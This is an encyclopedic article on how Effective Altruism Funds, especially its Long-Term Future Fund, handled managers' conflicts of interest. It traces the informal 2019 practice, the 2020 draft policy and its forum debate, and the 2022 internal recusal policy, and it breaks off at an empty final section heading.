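# Conflicts of interest at Effective Altruism Funds: the policy, recusals and criticism

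## How the funds chose grants and handled conflicts informally, 2017–2019

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) is a set of pooled charitable funds inspired by effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and labour do the most good. Donors pick a fund by cause, and its managers choose the recipients. In the early years there were four funds. Three covered global development, animal welfare and the effective altruism community itself. The fourth, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), aims to make global catastrophes less likely and has spent much of its money on AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, started EA Funds in 2017. EA Funds says the idea came from CEA staff, who drew on a donor lottery and on a donor-advised fund run by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. CEA operated the funds until the end of 2020, when they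 became a separate project under the same parent charity.

A conflict of interest is a tie between a fund manager and an applicant that could bias the manager's judgement or appear to others to bias it. A manager can disclose the tie internally, to colleagues or the chair, or publicly, to donors in a grant report. Managers can also recuse themselves, either fully, from the discussion and the vote, or partially, from the vote alone. Disclosure lets colleagues discount the manager's arguments. Full recusal keeps both the manager's arguments and their knowledge out of the discussion, and at EA Funds the manager with the tie was often the one who knew the applicant best.

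### From application to grant

The LTFF's April 2019 round shows in the most detail how the fund chose grants. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's five managers and the head of the web forum LessWrong, published the results and answered questions below the post for weeks. Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) lists the 23 grants the managers recommended, worth $923,150 in total, out of almost 100 applications.

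The managers first scored each application from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet, mostly without consulting one another, and abstained when they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls about every application that had at least one supporter, contacted referees, interviewed some applicants and revised the scores. Almost every approved grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

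Some managers disliked the result. Habryka thought the method favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. So halfway through the review they tried another method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, largely at their own discretion, and separately how to spend 45%, and the group added up the 45% proposals until the money ran out. Any manager could veto any grant. The new list differed from the old one by one grant added and one removed, and the managers adopted the new method. This matters for conflicts of interest because, under the 15% rule, one enthusiastic manager could get a grant approved unless a colleague objected.

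The managers could only recommend grants to CEA, which held the money. CEA then checked whether each grant fitted its own charitable purposes and whether it could make the payment. Habryka guessed that one or two grants would fail at this stage. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout page lists 21 grantees and a total of $875,150, which is two grants and $48,000 less than he had announced.

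### Why managers knew the applicants

At first a single person ran each fund, and Beckstead ran two, the LTFF and the community fund. While he chose grants for these funds' small donors, his day job was at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation active in both fields. In *EA Community Building*, Beckstead (2017) introduced himself as a program officer there who supported the growth of the effective altruism community. He was still a program officer in 2018, when a critic complained that his two funds had made one grant each while more than $1.5 million remained unspent. An undated staff page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Nick Beckstead*, lists him as board chair of CEA's American arm and a board member of its parent charity while he worked at Open Philanthropy, but it does not establish that he held those seats while he managed a fund.

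In late 2018 CEA put teams in charge of three of the four funds and kept Elie Hassenfeld as sole manager of the global development fund. One benefit CEA expected was that team members would together know more people and so hear of more projects. Matt Fallshaw, the LTFF's new chair, told a sceptical reader that he had picked his colleagues partly for their connections, including connections to likely grantees.

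Fallshaw himself had such ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. He had recently left its board and was spending nearly half his time on its projects. The following April the fund recommended $50,000 for MIRI. CEA had mentioned his work there in its public biography of him, but Habryka didn't mention it when he argued for the grant, and the published write-up leaves open whether Fallshaw voted.

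The Animal Welfare Fund was stricter in one instance. Its chair, Lewis Bollard, had given two seats to staff of Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches and recommends animal charities. When readers objected to the quality of its research, he conceded that he should have picked the two people himself, and said the fund would not give money to their employer now that they had joined.

### Grants to the charity that housed the funds

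CEA also applied to the funds for grants. According to EA Funds' *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)*, a help page from around the end of 2020, neither CEA nor the managers took a fee, and CEA was paying the project's running costs. Managers could grant money to CEA if they thought that was the best use of it, but nobody required or encouraged them to. By then, CEA had received grants from both the LTFF and the community fund, which had been renamed the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF).

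EA Funds' help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* states that the EAIF had given CEA both unrestricted money for general operations and money for particular projects, above all its programme of grants to local community builders. The EAIF had also funded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Forethought Foundation, both legally part of the same parent charity as CEA. The page lists three safeguards: the fund's managers were independent of the parent charity, the applications went through the normal public procedure, and managers with close links to a recipient had to recuse themselves from advocating for the grant. It does not make clear whether those managers also had to abstain from voting. As long as CEA made the final check, it was also clearing grants to itself, a conflict that no fund manager's recusal could remove.

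### What readers said about grants to acquaintances

Readers of the April list quickly noticed that the grants skewed towards people the team had dealt with before, because Habryka had pointed this out. Asked why applications failed, he said he often could not assess a person without spending time he did not have, and that this probably explained the skew.

One commenter found that understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting money. Another thought that EA Funds should not take on managers who lacked the time to vet strangers, and suggested that if time was that short, managers could judge proposals blind or ask every applicant the same structured questions. A third, trying to turn the complaints into rules, suggested as an example that grantmakers should recuse themselves from grants to their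 friends.

Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up. The managers usually relied on a referral from someone they trusted, or on good judgement the applicant had shown in public. A referral from the economist Tyler Cowen helped one applicant, although Habryka had encountered Cowen only once, in an email chain. When a reader supposed that managers met their grantees at parties, Habryka answered that he hardly went to any and knew people from working on problems with them. Another reader believed that most of the team lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka said that only he did, and that the team had been put together so that its members' networks would not overlap.

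Habryka estimated that checking a stranger properly took at least five extra hours and often ten, and he expected that grants made without such checks would on average do harm. He put the extra work for a round of that size at 250 to 500 hours within a month. The managers were unpaid, and nearly all had other full-time jobs. A reader countered that two people working full-time for a month did not seem excessive for giving away almost $1 million. Habryka agreed that the fund should invest more in vetting and was considering a part-time assistant, but he thought the LTFF already did more assessment per dollar than almost any other funder in its field.

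These answers deal better with the suspicion of cronyism than with the complaint about access. A referral from a friend of a friend still depends on a network, and Habryka said that without any such link it was often very hard to judge an applicant's competence. The fund's defenders argued that this network was what made the fund useful. One commenter presumed that 20 of the 23 grants went to projects that neither individual donors nor big foundations would have found, but nobody had checked this. Others worried that hostile comments would discourage managers from publishing their reasoning at all.

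### The practice in 2019

After the next round, in August 2019, a reader asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest. Habryka answered that they had no very concrete policy yet and described what they had been doing.

A manager with a possible conflict left a comment on the applicant's row in the voting spreadsheet. A colleague who suspected one could do the same. The other managers read the details and decided whether the person should withdraw from voting. If the vote of someone with a tie had mattered to the outcome, the managers described the tie in the public report, and sometimes a colleague with less of a connection added a separate assessment. How they treated a tie depended on its kind:

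| Tie to the applicant | Usual treatment, as Habryka described it |
|---|---|
| Past work together | Noted internally and in the public report; the manager still votes |
| Shared house or flat | Reluctance to rely on that manager's word alone; the fund usually seeks outside references |
| Long friendship | Probably noted internally and in the public report |
| Romantic relationship, past or present | The manager would probably not vote |
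| Personal quarrel | Usually left out of the public report |

He said he could not be certain that the managers had always flagged such ties. The rule on romance described what he expected to happen, since he did not think the situation had ever come up. He described one case in which a manager met and started dating a potential grantee after the votes were final, but he did not believe it had influenced anything.

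The group formally decided who withdrew, but Habryka said it had so far always agreed with the individual manager's own view of whether to do so. He was confident that the veto would stop a grant if one manager thought another had a strong conflict and there was no independent evidence for the grant. The veto is a reasonable guard against favouritism, but it does much less for an applicant whom a manager dislikes, because it can only stop a grant. The public reports were also little help to such an applicant, since they covered the applicants the managers had recommended.

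### Stag Lynn and the Center for Applied Rationality

The August round included $23,000 for Stag Lynn, a young Latvian with several mathematics olympiad results, to spend a year building technical skills for AI safety work. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended him, disclosed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report that Lynn was living with him when the fund made the grant and was helping him with odd jobs. The arrangement lasted about a month and a half. To compensate for the conflict, Zhu included notes by Habryka, who praised Lynn's independent thinking and his work for two summer programmes for gifted students.

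This was the most careful form of the informal practice, and donors could see exactly what the problem was. But the second opinion came from another manager of the same fund, who also knew Lynn and liked him, and neither man cited an outside referee. Three of the four grants Zhu wrote up in that round carried a line headed "potential conflict of interest", and of those three, only Lynn's came with a second assessment. The other two were $10,000 for the note-taking company Roam Research, whose chief executive was a friend and former housemate of Zhu's, and $20,000 for Alexander Siegenfeld, a friend from Zhu's student days at MIT. In April, Habryka had been the main advocate of a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in his group house. Habryka named the shared house as a reason for hesitation and relied on a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, who was already working with Flexman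 and had asked for money to hire him.

In April, the fund recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. This was the biggest grant of the round, at about 16% of the total. It cannot have been one of the two grants that dropped out before payment, since those totalled $48,000. Habryka wrote the case for the grant and included his reservations. CFAR's founders had left, he thought it was struggling to attract talent, and he doubted that its workshops would stay as good as they had been. He recommended the money mainly because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute and might otherwise have had to let many of its staff go.

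He later added the disclosure at the top of that write-up. LessWrong was receiving operational support from CFAR, which technically made him a CFAR employee, although LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring. He said he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR as an organisation, but admitted he was slightly more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals there because he worked one floor away from them.

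All of this concerns his candour, which the length of his criticisms supports. The edit does not address LessWrong's reliance on CFAR for services or the risk, by his own account, that CFAR would lose staff without the grant. The list of ties he gave later that year also includes only past work and omits a current employer. In August the Long-Term Future Fund recommended another $150,000 for CFAR but did not pay it. The fund grouped CFAR with applicants who had found other money or changed their plans.

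The reader who had asked about conflicts thanked Habryka for a thorough answer. Another reader wrote that the explanation had helped them decide how far to trust the fund, and that it should have been in the grant report. Habryka said he had felt odd giving such an informal procedure that much prominence. He expected to have something more formal by the next round. CEA was already drafting a policy that would be stricter about managers recommending grants to their own organisations, but it left out most of the other ties on his list.

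## The 2020 draft policy: disclose most ties, recuse for few

By February 2020, two conflict-of-interest policies were being drafted. CEA was working on one for all the funds, covering managers' jobs, board seats and financial interests. On 5 February, Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, published a draft supplement for the LTFF alone, which dealt mostly with friendship, romance and shared homes. He had written it a few weeks earlier with some CEA staff and the other managers. He said he was not very attached to any of it, and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, whether the overall approach was a good idea.

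### CEA's rule on a manager's own organisation

A commenter called Larks noticed that the supplement had nothing on managers who worked for an applicant or took money from one. Larks supposed this would mainly concern Habryka, because of CFAR, and possibly Alex Zhu. Habryka answered by quoting the CEA draft, which covered the case. It counted an organisation as a manager's own if the manager

- worked or volunteered there, or had worked there in the last 12 months;
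- reasonably expected to work there in the foreseeable future;
- sat on its board or had a similar advisory role;
- had a substantial financial interest in it; or
- had a close relative or intimate partner who worked there.

A manager could not propose a grant to their own organisation or take part in the decision. If a colleague proposed one, the manager could argue against it but not for it. The manager could also supply relevant facts neutrally, usually in answer to questions.

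That last exception assumes that people favour their employers. They usually do, but the definition also covers an employer the manager left 11 months ago, and a manager who had left after a quarrel could still have argued for a rejection.

For Habryka, the rule covered both LessWrong and CFAR. If it had applied to the April 2019 CFAR grant, he could have shared his doubts with colleagues and answered their questions, but someone else would have had to propose the grant, argue for it and vote on it. He warned Larks that the CEA draft was not yet fully approved and had some incomplete sentences.

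### Habryka's supplement for the LTFF

Habryka sorted ties by the action each required. Managers had to tell their colleagues about some ties, and the fund had to publish some if it recommended the grant. The most serious ones blocked the grant or kept the manager from voting on it. He expected a significant share of grants to go to people the managers already had dealings with, so he wanted few ties to lead to recusal and planned to compensate by being very open about the rest.

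| Tie to the applicant | What the draft called for |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Recusal |
| Close family relationship | Recusal |
| Substantial past relationship that ended more than a year ago | Publication, if the manager does not step aside and the fund makes the grant |
| "Metamour" (the partner of one's partner) | The same |
| Shared house or flat | The same |
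| Partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them for money | The same |
| Close friendship, or work together on a significant project | Disclosure but not recusal |
| Manager is assessing the applicant for an unrelated job or grant | Disclosure but not recusal |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing, though the draft encouraged disclosure if it seemed relevant |

He defined the vaguer terms with numbers. A past relationship was "substantial" if it had involved more than three dates or lasted more than two weeks. A close friend was someone the manager had spent about four hours a month with over the last year, one-on-one or in a small group. A joint project was significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or had taken more than 50 hours. For close friends and joint projects, the draft left open whether the manager had to tell donors or only colleagues.

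Recusals, and the ties behind them, would generally stay private. A manager with a two-year-old romance could skip the vote and keep the relationship private, or vote and let the fund disclose it. This gave managers a reason to recuse themselves when a tie was embarrassing. Donors would also hear least about the strongest ties, because those led to recusal.

The supplement and the CEA draft conflicted in one case, when a manager's partner worked for the applicant. Under the supplement, the manager only had to disclose the tie publicly. The CEA draft counted the partner's employer as the manager's own organisation, so the manager had to recuse. Habryka meant his rules to add to CEA's, so the stricter rule presumably applied.

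An addendum listed further reasons to disclose, which managers could weigh for themselves. Some concerned unequal power, such as when the applicant was badly short of money or early in their career. Others included favours received, shared drug use, an intense retreat together, or a manager's expectation that saying no would be unusually hard. The addendum also covered past quarrels (including online ones), membership of a group the manager had fought with, and competition between the applicant's project and the manager's own. This gave applicants whom a manager disliked a little more protection than before, but the factors were not binding. Habryka also planned no conflict statements for rejected applicants, because the fund did not reveal who had applied. He admitted that this left many decisions without accountability. A commenter, MichaelStJules, suggested sending rejected applicants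 a short write-up that they could publish.

### Who should vote

Will Bradshaw considered the policy too lax. He thought it fairly obvious that a close friendship or active collaboration should require recusal, and that any personal friendship should require disclosure. Ozzie Gooen was surprised that recusal was a last resort. Since the fund had several managers in different places, he argued, one could be the applicant's contact while others decided, much as a company has other people interview a candidate whom an employee has recommended. Recusal would also, he said, spare managers' friends the awkwardness of being judged by them.

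Habryka replied that recusal was a pretty bad tool for a team like his. For most grants, only one or two managers had enough context to assess the project and the people, and they were also the most likely to have ties. Nobody worked for the fund full-time, and the whole team realistically had no more than an hour for any one grant, so a manager who stepped aside could not pass on everything their opinion was based on. The others would have to give up the grant or take their colleague's word for it. If they relied on their colleague's word, their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted the conflicted colleague, and the fund would be less accountable than if that colleague had voted openly.

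He expected that if friendship alone led to recusal, very often only one manager would be left to vote. He proposed instead putting more work into grants whose only strong supporters had a weak conflict, above all by getting outside references, and relying on colleagues to veto any grant that looked like favouritism. The conflicted manager's vote would still count. He considered having the policy give it less weight, but worried that the managers would have to rewrite the rule whenever they changed how they voted.

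Larks pointed out that this kind of recusal required little compared with that of a US Supreme Court justice, who takes no part in the debate or the vote. Larks thought other managers should research the application themselves, because the policy would achieve nothing if managers with large conflicts ended up making the decision anyway. Independent research would also, Larks thought, reduce an unfair bias towards people already "in the community".

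A user called Anonymous 7 doubted that people could judge such cases fairly, and could not imagine voting objectively on a housemate, a close friend, a partner's boss or an ex from two years before. The user argued that recusal would lose most of its drawbacks if recused managers could still give colleagues their analysis and a recommendation, and that hiding the vote from them would let colleagues disagree more freely. Ben Pace answered that chief executives often live with, work beside and befriend their closest staff, and that many still make sensible decisions about firing them. Habryka was more willing to concede the point about housemates, at least in small homes. He had lived in group houses of 18 or more people and barely knew many of them, so he suggested a cut-off at around seven.

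Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the LTFF who became head of EA Funds later that year, reopened the argument in May 2020. He thought recusal had minimal downsides because the other managers could still vote for the grant and the recused manager could still tell them about the applicant. Somebody else would also have to investigate, which Habryka said he wanted. Vollmer considered a veto less reliable because it depended on colleagues paying attention. He wanted a fairly restrictive policy for all the funds.

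Habryka answered that, in the cases he had seen, people who recused themselves stopped arguing for the grant, which then became much less likely to go through unless the team had another expert. Recusal therefore penalized projects for getting to know grantmakers, and it penalized grantmakers for getting close to work that excited them. He thought this especially damaging to hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, because the people who understand why an unusual project might work tend to know those doing it. Colleagues with hundreds of hours to talk to each other might be able to draw out what a recused manager knew, but the LTFF did not have that time, and he had never seen a group do it successfully.

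Vollmer and Habryka disagreed mainly about whether a recused manager's knowledge would still reach the others, and neither offered a documented case. Even if it did, Larks's objection would still apply unless somebody had time to check that knowledge. Habryka had told Vollmer that a single manager investigated most grants while the rest provided only basic oversight. That explains why losing that person was so damaging, but one person's bias also does the most harm under this arrangement. Gooen was more interested in eventually finding the resources for a stricter policy, which would have dealt with both problems. Until then, the fund had to choose between losing some good grants and relying on judgements that nobody else had properly checked.

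### Privacy and plain words

Commenters also worried about how disclosure would affect applicants. Anonymous_Poster doubted that the fund should ever publish past romances, because people might regret the disclosure later, feel pressured to agree to it to get the money, or not apply at all. HowieL agreed, especially if the threshold was a two-week relationship. Habryka saw no good alternative, since automatic recusal at that threshold seemed worse to him and he thought not disclosing was also bad.

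Pace noted that grantees saw every write-up before publication. Habryka added that they could ask the fund to change it, or to rerun the vote without the manager concerned, which would leave nothing to publish. MichaelStJules wanted applicants to be able to request a particular manager's recusal from the start. That would have been kinder, since applicants waiting for a grant are in a poor position to object to a draft report.

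Bradshaw accepted the worry about privacy but thought it much weaker for friendships than for romantic relationships. HowieL saw a different problem with friendships. If everyone knew the exact threshold for disclosure, a manager who disclosed nothing would publicly reveal that a given friend was not a close one.

Commenters also argued about the draft's explicit wording. rmoehn imagined a conservative donor checking the small print and finding "metamour", "consumption of drugs" and repeated mentions of sex. HowieL thought other institutions might well have the same conflicts but describe them as "important social relationships", so candour would make the LTFF look like the fund whose staff all took psychedelics with the grantees. bmg compared a generally worded policy to a lawyer's suit, since both show that you know what people expect of you, and thought the explicit terms were unlikely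 to win over donors but might scare off a few.

Habryka replied that much professional language exists to limit accountability. He said that more than half of the specific conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, inside effective altruism and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' high-level policies had basically not addressed them. This was his strongest argument for explicit rules, but readers could not check it because he offered the details only in private messages. He also said he would rather have a small group of dedicated donors than appeal mildly to a large one.

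Larks thought that disclosure was working as intended if it put some donors off. Stefan Schubert objected that this depends on what the disclosure contains, and rmoehn objected that the content should put donors off, not the wording. As a compromise, Habryka was open to linking prominently to a general policy and putting the detailed version on the forum. He also liked rmoehn's suggested edits, which kept most of the substance and made the sexual terms less conspicuous.

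### An outside board

On the day he published the draft, Habryka suggested a small external board with authority over difficult cases. By default its members would be CEA staff, but he wondered about a board with broader support in the community. Anonymous_Poster wanted such a board for past romances in particular, which it could handle by requiring recusal or ruling that there was no problem, without anything having to become public. Gooen found the idea reasonable but doubted that it would help much, because good people might not want the responsibility and respected people might be uncomfortable lending their names to such a lax policy.

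Within a day or so Habryka himself was leaning against having a board. He thought the managers were already short of time and board members would have even less. In dysfunctional organisations he often saw layers of boards that mainly spread responsibility until nobody had anything at stake, and he thought successful companies avoided this. HowieL replied that markets hold companies to account but not charities. In HowieL's view, apparently unbiased board members would only need to prevent huge errors, not get every decision exactly right, and that might take very little time.

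Hamish Hobbs made the least burdensome proposal. A manager would report any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced the decision, and a third party, perhaps someone at CEA or another manager, would choose a remedy, such as recusal, publication, a second opinion or nothing. This could take one exchange of emails and a private record, and Hobbs said the Australian public service did something similar. His proposal answers most of Habryka's complaint about bureaucracy. The draft also oddly let managers decide for themselves whether to step aside in many of the listed cases, which Hobbs's proposal would have changed.

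### The comparison with Open Philanthropy

Habryka argued that his draft was stricter than the practice of the two funders he considered most relevant, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy staff had worked on the projects that grew into CSET, and some of them later took jobs there. He doubted that these staff had recused themselves, since they knew the most about the grants. He acknowledged that he did not know either funder's internal policy.

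Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires staff who investigate a grant to report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them before deciding. Open Philanthropy used to publish these relationships too, but in August 2017 it generally stopped, and it removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It said that its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

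Larks thought this was a bad policy and an even worse model for the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had justified its general move towards secrecy by saying that its reasoning was too complex to explain or might help hostile people, but neither reason seemed to apply to conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy also mainly advised a very small number of donors, who presumably could see private details and had considerable influence over it. The LTFF took money from the public, and its donors had only the published reports to rely on. Larks compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, which has to disclose almost nothing, and the LTFF to a listed one, which has to disclose a lot.

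Habryka said he wanted to copy only Open Philanthropy's reluctance to recuse, and intended to stay very open about conflicts. Larks had some reason to interpret him differently, because Habryka had earlier cited the end of public disclosure as evidence against erring on the side of caution. Vollmer added in May that Open Philanthropy made most of its grants outside the effective altruism community, where its staff had fewer ties. Habryka replied that grantmakers make friends in whatever field they fund.

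None of them discussed whether the person with the tie also helped decide on the grant, which matters more for recusal. At Open Philanthropy, the investigator reported the tie to someone else, who decided whether to approve the grant, whereas an LTFF manager with a tie usually had a vote. Open Philanthropy's example therefore supports letting a conflicted person investigate, but gives much less support for letting them help decide. Its practice is quite close to the division of labour that Gooen had asked for. In a later summary of its rules, Open Philanthropy describes a review by its legal team, which can require an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant.

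### Whether the fund adopted the draft

There is no sign that the draft took effect. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, the first after the draft, covers 13 grantees and $488,350 and has no notes on conflicts or recusals. This is weak evidence, because the managers may have had no ties that the draft would have made public, and the draft kept recusals private. Two of the grantees, Bradshaw and Pablo Stafforini, had commented on the draft, which suggests that the community around the fund was small.

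The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report is better evidence. Some donors had asked in a survey how the fund dealt with conflicts, and EA Funds was still developing a policy in response. It planned stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances, which Habryka had argued against. The report also discloses two recusals. Adam Gleave, a new manager, did not discuss or vote on a $75,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a graduate student. Asya Bergal, another new manager, did the same for a $75,000 grant to AI Impacts, where she worked as a contractor. Both recusals fit CEA's rule on a manager's own organisation, although under the supplement they would normally have stayed private.

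In December, during a public question session titled *Long-Term Future Fund*, Vollmer said he could recall one conflict from 2019 that the fund may not have handled well. He believed that better policies and practices would now prevent a repeat, and he hoped to publish an updated policy when he got to it. The following March, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) mentioned that members of the appointments committee had recused themselves in accordance with a conflict of interest policy. When a reader asked whether the policy was public, Vollmer said it was not, but that he hoped to publish it within weeks. The text he shared in January 2022 made recusal the default.

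## The 2022 internal policy and the calls for published rules, 2022–2023

Ofer, the reader who had asked in March 2021 whether EA Funds' conflict of interest policy was public, asked again on 10 January 2022. Vollmer replied on 13 January, in a comment under the old announcement by Jonas_ and SamDeere. He said he still meant to publish a polished policy, but it would take a while because the team was short of staff. In the meantime, he pasted in the "beta version" that managers were working under, which was a few hundred words long and opened with a warning that it was unfinished.

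The 2022 internal policy gave managers two principles, and most of it was an attempt to satisfy both. Managers were to avoid real and apparent conflicts, which could impair decisions and permanently damage donors' trust. They were also to make sure that relevant information still reached the people deciding, and the rules were not to seriously hamper grant evaluation.

### What managers had to do

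Under the 2022 policy, a potential conflict was any relationship that could significantly bias a manager's judgement, or make it look biased. The examples were romantic or sexual relationships, close work relationships, close friendships and living together. The policy left out Habryka's numerical thresholds from 2020, so managers had to judge for themselves which friendships were close.

A manager with such a tie told the fund's chair, and a chair with one told the executive director of EA Funds. Neither had to say what kind of tie it was, though a rough indication of how serious it was could help. This largely addressed the privacy concerns of 2020, but a chair might have to handle a conflict without knowing whether it arose from a romance or a friendship.

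The default was full recusal. The manager also gave up access to the document in which colleagues evaluated the application, without looking at it first, so that the others could speak freely. If the applicant was a partner or best friend, the colleagues voted in that document instead of their usual database, presumably to keep the manager from seeing the votes. If the chair had a tie to the applicant, someone else had to oversee the grant, such as the executive director or the chair of another fund.

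Recused managers could still discuss the applicant with their colleagues, as an outside referee could. Vollmer's text gave the example of a community-building project by a manager's close friend. The manager steps aside but reads the version of the application that the fund normally sends to referees, then gives their thoughts to the colleague investigating the grant. That colleague adds them to the evaluation document and makes sure the other managers take them into account appropriately. Vollmer had wanted recusal to work this way in 2020.

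If the fund couldn't evaluate an application without the recused manager, it would consider passing it to another good grantmaker. When that was difficult and following the rules would get in the way of a good decision, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one. The chair and the executive director had to discuss any such case carefully and consider extra precautions. The exception was a partial concession to Habryka, who had argued that recusal prevents good grants when only one person understands them.

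Unlike Habryka's draft, the policy also had penalties. For a mild breach, the chair or executive director might recommend more caution, and for a moderate one they might issue a warning. In severe cases, they could remove the manager, and the grant money could be returned. Vollmer didn't say who would return it. If the grantee had to, they could lose a grant because of something a manager had concealed.

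Managers did not have to mention conflicts or recusals in the public grant reports, though they could if they found it useful. Habryka had wanted few recusals and a lot of publication, but the policy called for many recusals and made publication optional. Donors therefore had little chance of noticing a breach. Enforcement depended on the chair and the executive director, who mostly had to rely on managers to report their own ties. The policy did not say whom the executive director should report to. That gap could have mattered in 2021, when Vollmer was both executive director and acting chair of the EAIF for a few months.

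### One application under three sets of rules

The second example in Vollmer's text was almost exactly this: a researcher applies to the LTFF for money to work on a technical AI safety problem, and shares a small flat with the only manager who knows the area. The case was realistic, since Stag Lynn and Connor Flexman had both lived with the manager who recommended them in 2019.

| | 2019 practice | 2020 draft | 2022 policy |
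|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the manager tells | All colleagues, in the voting spreadsheet | All colleagues | The chair, without having to mention the flat |
| Whether the manager votes | Probably, unless colleagues object | If the manager chooses to | No, by default |
| How the fund makes up for the tie | Outside references, and any colleague can veto | Publication; Habryka also favoured outside references and vetoes | The manager speaks only as a referee, and the fund may pass the application on |
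| If nobody else can judge the project | The grant depends on the references | The manager votes, or the grant probably fails | The chair and executive director may allow the grant anyway |
| What donors learn | The tie, if the manager's vote mattered | The tie, if the manager voted and the fund made the grant | Possibly nothing |

Under any of these rules, the researcher could receive a grant that rests largely on a flatmate's opinion. In 2019 the other managers would have had to agree to this, and donors could have read about it afterwards. The 2020 draft was much the same, except that the manager could keep the shared flat private by not voting. The 2022 policy was stricter for managers but less useful to outsiders. The chair and the executive director, who might also consult the trustees, decided whether to make an exception, and donors had no right to hear of it.

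How strict the rules were depends on how often the fund used the exception. In Vollmer's example, the fund could consider an exception if the other grantmakers in the area were too busy or, in the fund's own view, didn't have great judgement. Neither condition is hard to meet, and a few months later an LTFF manager described all grantmakers in the field as extremely busy.

### How managers applied the policy

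That manager had joined the fund as a guest in mid-January 2022, within days of Vollmer's comment, while working full-time elsewhere. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch Zhang (2022) wrote that conflicts of interest were unavoidable for anyone trying to do the most good as a grantmaker in effective altruism, because the movement was small and its fields, such as AI safety or forecasting, were even smaller. Like Habryka, he thought the fund would make worse decisions if the managers with the most ties always stepped aside.

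Linch at first recused himself over even small conflicts, but by May he mostly followed what he took to be the general practice. He would definitely recuse himself over a romantic partner, very likely over someone he worked or lived with, and probably over a close friend. He would disclose any weaker tie but still take part by default. He also consciously tried not to become too friendly with grantees, which he called doing "more recusals in reverse". None of the written rules had required this, and it is the only one of these measures that prevents a conflict without depriving the fund of any knowledge.

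Ofer quoted Vollmer's text in the comments and asked whether this was consistent with it. Caleb Parikh, who had recently replaced Vollmer as head of EA Funds, thought it was. He said that he and the chairs had some oversight of conflicts, and that managers often came to them when unsure what to do. He added that they often advised managers to proceed as usual or to recuse themselves only partially.

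Linch's scale fits the written policy fairly well. Under both, romantic relationships, shared homes and close working relationships are reasons for recusal. Vollmer had called recusal a "default suggestion", so a manager who would only probably recuse himself over a close friend was not clearly breaking a rule. Weaker ties may not have counted as conflicts at all.

Parikh's account is harder to reconcile with the written policy. Under the written default, a manager with a conflict left the discussion and lost access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. Under a partial recusal, the manager stayed in the discussion and could argue for the grant, and colleagues had to voice their doubts in front of them. Parikh was describing cases that managers had brought to him because they were unsure, and these were probably milder than average. He gave no figures, so it is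 impossible to tell how often managers with a close friend or housemate among the applicants left the discussion. But Vollmer's text doesn't include partial recusal, and someone who had read only that text would have expected something stricter than what Parikh often advised.

### When a friend's vote decides the grant

A commenter called aogara, who described himself as a bit of an outsider to the AI safety community in Berkeley, had been surprised by how often grantmakers there had close relationships with the people they funded. He asked others whether such ties threatened the movement's standards of reasoning.

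Ofer's best guess, from public information, was that funders concerned with the long-term future were not strict enough about conflicts of interest. Ofer thought it better not to fund a project related to human-made existential risks if it could get money only with the vote of the applicant's close friend. In this field it is often very hard to tell whether an ambitious project will do good or harm, which leaves a lot of room for bias and self-deception. Ofer also thought that a detailed policy, probably a public one, should tell grantmakers how to handle conflicts, so that they never have to decide for themselves.

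When aogara pressed him, Linch guessed that conflicts of interest had a pretty small effect on the movement's thinking compared with other things that distort it. He couldn't easily check this against other communities because he couldn't think of a similar one with similar levels of conflict. His guess may well be right, but it doesn't answer Ofer, because conflicts could have little effect on what the movement believes overall and still decide particular grants.

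Some of Linch's other observations favour Ofer's rule. He believed that the best grants were far better than the marginal ones, even judged in advance, and that LTFF managers agreed much more often than they disagreed about which grants were best. If so, a grant that passes only because of a friend's vote is probably marginal, and the fund loses little by rejecting it. The exception would be a project so specialised that only the friend can see its value. Linch allowed that such projects exist, since he thought some specialists at Open Philanthropy could spot excellent grants that the LTFF normally could not.

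He also reported that when the fund rejected a project after seriously considering it, this was usually because the managers doubted the applicant's fit for the project. Friendship biases a manager's opinion of the applicant, so it is a bigger problem here than it would be if the managers mainly assessed budgets and research designs.

Several people had asked in 2020 for more investigation by a neutral colleague, but this would help less if Linch was right that extra time on a grant rarely changes the decision. A commenter called Yitz asked whether anyone had tested that. Managers could write down their first impressions of a set number of grants, research them further and count how often they changed their minds. Nobody in the thread reported having done so. Such a test, limited to grants where a manager had a tie, would have been more informative than most of the arguments about recusal.

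### Calls to publish the rules

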